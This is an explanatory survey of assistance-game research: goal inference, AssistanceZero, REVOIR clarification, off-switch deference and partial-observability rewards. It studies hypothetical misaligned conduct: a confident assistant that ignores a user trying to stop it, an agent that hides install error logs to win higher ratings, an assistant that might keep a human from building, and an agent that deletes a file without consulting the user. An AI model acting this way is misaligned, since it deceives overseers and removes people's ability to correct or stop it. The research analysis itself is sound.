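A robot can learn about people's goals from the state of its surroundings as well as by asking questions. Shah notes in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. A path worn around a flower bed suggests that nobody wants the flowers trampled, even if nobody thinks to mention it. But a robot that simply maximized the reward inferred from such evidence would tend to leave everything as it was. Shah's remedy, as in an assistance game, is to have the robot maximize a reward known only to the human, treating the state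 of the world as a first clue and updating its belief as they interact.

### Building houses without asking

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The human has a house blueprint that the assistant can't see, and both can place and break blocks. The reward is 1 for each correct change and −1 for each incorrect one.

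Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard algorithm for learning by trial and error. It failed because the assistant's changes were mostly wrong early in training, so it learned to do almost nothing, much like the trained agents that stop asking questions. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the blueprint and the human's next moves, and a search uses these predictions to simulate the results of each action. The table shows averages over 1,000 houses that the assistants hadn't seen in training, with a program imitating the human player.

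| Assistant | Share of the house finished | Human's actions | Share built by the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.8% | 200 | — |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with extra incentives to build | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

One of the extra incentives in the third row was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might try to keep the human from building so that it could do the work itself.

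They also trained an assistant to imitate an expert human helper. A more realistic simulated player needed 245 actions alone, 241 with the imitator and 179 with AssistanceZero. Real players rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and a human expert's at 4.0. When a player broke one or two blocks that AssistanceZero had misplaced, it often removed the others that shared the mistake.

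The assistant in Laidlaw and colleagues' game learned about the player's goal from what the player built and corrected. This is good evidence that an agent can learn about a goal without any reward for learning. It is weaker evidence that an agent would learn to ask questions, because the game has no action for asking one. Laidlaw and colleagues expect that a language model trained in a similar game would learn to ask, but they didn't test this.

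### Deciding whether to ask

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tests an assistant that can ask the user clarifying questions. The method, REVOIR, involves no training. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. For each question it might ask, the assistant simulates the user's answer, updates the weights and estimates how good its best action would then be. It asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the burden on the user.

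In a household simulation, the assistant cooks for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of preferences for unfamiliar users and 58.8% for users whose preferences it had seen as examples. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, although it asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about 6 percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked.

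The other test used ambiguous factual questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that valued questions by information gain. The two gave answers of similar quality, but with GPT-5.4-mini the methods based on uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. When the user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections in total. None of the other methods compared on a small Llama model adjusted in this way.

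More reasoning didn't have the same effect. Without REVOIR, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications at any reasoning effort above low, and its answers didn't consistently improve. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to check whether it had understood the question.

Language models played all the users in these tests. The assistant's model of the user differed from the one that produced the answers, which makes the tests fairer, but real people may be vaguer or less patient. REVOIR also evaluates only one question at a time, so it can miss pairs of questions that are useful only together.

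### Wrong beliefs about the goal

In an assistance game, the designer has to choose the right prior over rewards instead of the right reward. If the assistant initially assigns 98% probability to the draft when 80% would be correct, it is already too confident to ask, and the user gets 2 on average instead of 9. If the user wants both files archived and the prior doesn't include that possibility, the assistant may treat "neither" as a garbled answer and delete one of the files.

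The usual reply is that a broad prior is easier to get right than a single reward. In REVOIR, a language model can add a meaning such as "archive both" to the list after hearing the user's answer. AssistanceZero shows that a huge set of goals isn't in itself an obstacle. But its goals were all houses, with one point for each correct block, and nobody has a comparable description of everything people care about. A small error in that description might matter much more than a misplaced block.

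A further difficulty is that the agent stops deferring once it is confident. Suppose the user has probability $e$ of making the wrong decision about whether to cancel. When the assistant is 80% sure of the goal, announcing its plan is worth $8-14e$, so it accepts being stopped as long as the user errs less than 43% of the time. When it is 99% sure, going ahead is worth 9.6 and announcing the plan is worth $9.9-10.2e$, so it ignores any user who errs more than about 3% of the time.

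Defenders can answer that the user should want this, because if the assistant's 99% is accurate, overruling a careless user serves the user's own goals better. But whether the 99% is accurate is the point in dispute, since people want to be able to stop an AI system chiefly in case its confidence is mistaken. Allowing $\theta$ to change over time would help somewhat. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep it fixed, so the robot's uncertainty tends to shrink permanently, whereas a robot that expects people to change their minds has a continuing reason to check. Even then, how much it defers still depends on its model of people.

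### Wrong beliefs about the human

The robot learns about $\theta$ by assuming how the human's actions depend on it. In the paperclip game, when the human makes one of each item, the robot can infer that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5 if the human is working as though alone, but only that it is between 0.45 and 0.55 if the human is teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats it as a distinctive feature of assistance games that the change in the robot's belief depends on the human's whole policy, including what they would have done with other goals.

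Assuming that people are perfectly rational is a poor choice even when they are trying to teach. In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human showed a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to find the rewarding areas itself. The robot did best when it assumed the human was fairly but not perfectly rational. A robot that assumed random behavior learned nothing, and one that assumed perfect rationality couldn't distinguish between the many goals for which the same route was best.

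People may not know what they want, either. *The assistive multi-armed bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still learning which of several options they like. Suppose a diner orders soup on Monday, fish on Tuesday and curry on Wednesday. A robot that takes each order as what the diner prefers will conclude that they like variety, when they may only be looking for a favorite. One of the researchers describes this setup as probably the simplest assistance game in which the human is also learning, in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*.

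One way to make the robot's assumptions more realistic is to include human error in what the robot has to infer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes both a person's tastes and the random errors in their choices among the hidden facts about that person. Malik and colleagues' method also drops the assumption that the human is rational.

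The other way is to fit the model to data. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. Programs that simply maximized the reward predicted these people badly and finished every house within 20 minutes. Programs that only imitated them predicted them well, but finished about 71% of a house on average in that time. Programs that combined imitation with planning finished 91%, close to the people's 95%, and produced some of the best assistants.

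Building houses is easier to predict than most of what people do, but the designer still has to trust that the model holds in situations nobody recorded. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that repeat many times. It measures performance by *assistance regret*, the gap between the reward the pair earned and what the best joint plan would have earned in hindsight.

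### Rewards that exist but go unseen

In an assistance game, the robot usually can't see the reward it is earning. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes it can, but an agent may be unable to see a reward when a sensor is switched off or an expert is out of the room. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) studies agents that must do something extra to see their rewards. The rewards count toward the agent's total whether or not it sees them.

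The main example is a corridor with a small coin near the agent and a large one at the far end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only after pushing a button, which reduces its reward. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent can't learn this unless it has pushed the button at some point.

Many exploration methods are *optimistic*. The agent assumes that anything it hasn't tried is excellent, tries it and lowers its estimate if the reward is smaller than expected. In the corridor, an optimistic agent starts with the same high estimate for both coins. It walks to the small coin because that one is nearer. It sees no reward there, so it keeps its estimate and returns to the same coin every time. It never pushes the button because pushing has a known penalty and no reward of its own.

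Posterior sampling has the same weakness as QMDP because it values each action as though the agent already knew the answer. Suppose an agent picks one of two coins every day for 100 days. One is worth 1 and the other 0.1, but the agent doesn't know which is which, and looking at the value of the coin it picked reduces its reward by 0.2. If it never looks, it averages 55 in total. If it looks on the first day, it averages 99.35. An agent using posterior sampling draws one possible world at random and acts as if it were true. It therefore never looks, because in either world the best policy is to take the better coin without looking.

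A Bayes-optimal planner would look on the first day without any bonus, but that requires a prior and a great deal of computation. Parisi and colleagues instead separate exploring from earning reward. Their agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state, and its current target is the pair with the lowest count, $N$. At step $t$ it heads for the target if

$$\frac{\ln t}{N}>\bar\beta,$$

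where $\bar\beta$ is a threshold set by the designer, and otherwise it does what it thinks will earn the most. With a threshold of 1, an agent that has taken a million steps explores only if it has tried something fewer than 14 times. To find its way, the agent learns a separate set of values that predict how soon it can reach each target. It can always see whether it has arrived, so these values don't depend on the hidden rewards.

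The agent provably tries everything infinitely often while the share of time it spends exploring falls to zero, so it eventually learns the best policy. The proof requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, that every reward is visible under some condition, and that a visible reward is always the true one.

They tested the method in small grid worlds where the large coin gave 1 and the small ones 0.1. The rewards were visible in one of six ways:

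- always;
- half the time, at random, except that the agent always saw rewards of zero;
- when the agent asked, for −0.2;
- while a monitor was on, which the agent switched with a button and which gave −0.2 per step;
- when the agent asked whichever of several experts was available, for −0.2;
- after the agent had taken the right sequence of actions, each of which gave −0.2.

A purely optimistic agent did best when rewards were visible and there was no randomness, but it often settled on a poor policy when rewards were hidden even half the time. Methods that added a bonus for rarely tried actions also failed in most runs of the harder versions, because the estimates they added it to were wrong. Only Parisi and colleagues' agent found the best policy in the vast majority of 100 runs in every world with every kind of monitor.

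These results measure what the agent had learned and exclude the reward it lost while learning. The researchers paused training at intervals and scored the policy the agent would follow if it stopped exploring. In one world, toxic clouds gave a reward of −10, and to try everything equally often, an agent has to keep walking into them. The method is therefore better suited to simulators than to settings where exploration can cause real harm. It also leaves the task reward unchanged, since a separate policy with its own targets handles exploration.

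### Raters who see part of the work

In RLHF, the rewards come from people, who may see only part of what an agent did. This violates Parisi and colleagues' last condition. When their monitor can't show the true reward, the agent knows it is missing, but a person who can't see the work properly usually gives a rating anyway. Laidlaw and colleagues cite Lang and co-authors (2024) and Williams and co-authors (2025) for the finding that people can be fooled into approving of unhelpful actions, so training on their ratings can encourage deception.

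Suppose an agent installs software and succeeds 80% of the time. A rater reads the log and gives 10 if it shows success and 0 if it shows an error. If it shows neither, the rater gives 9, because most installations work. An agent that logs everything averages 8. An agent that hides its error messages averages $0.8\times10+0.2\times9=9.8$, although it is no more reliable and its users no longer find out when an installation fails.

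The same ratings can also make good work worse. An agent that installs the software correctly without saying so gets a 9. If it adds a long report of its success, it gets a 10, even if reading the report wastes time that the user would value at half a point.

A rater who knew that the agent hid its errors would take silence as a sign of failure, so the agent would no longer benefit from hiding them. Part of the problem, then, is the rater's wrong model of the agent, just as a robot can have a wrong model of a human. But if a success and a failure produce the same log, even a perfectly rational rater can't tell them apart, and collecting more ratings of the same kind won't help.

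Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in assistance games, where the reward depends on the user's actual goal rather than the user's approval. A second language model would be given the goal and would judge whether the assistant had achieved it. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user, so that the assistant would have an incentive to fix bugs the user never noticed. This would remove the reward for fooling the user, but the assistant could still be rewarded for fooling the judge, so the judge needs access to what actually happened.

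Partial information can also weaken deference, and researchers have begun to study off-switch games in which neither side sees everything. Suppose the assistant is certain that deleting the draft is right because it has found a backup that the user doesn't know about. The user would cancel the deletion, for a reward of 0. Going ahead without asking gives 10, and showing the user the backup first gives 9. The assistant shares the user's goal exactly as the designer wrote it down, so it goes ahead without asking. If the user minds being left out, the assistant needs to consider it possible that the user's goal includes having a say.
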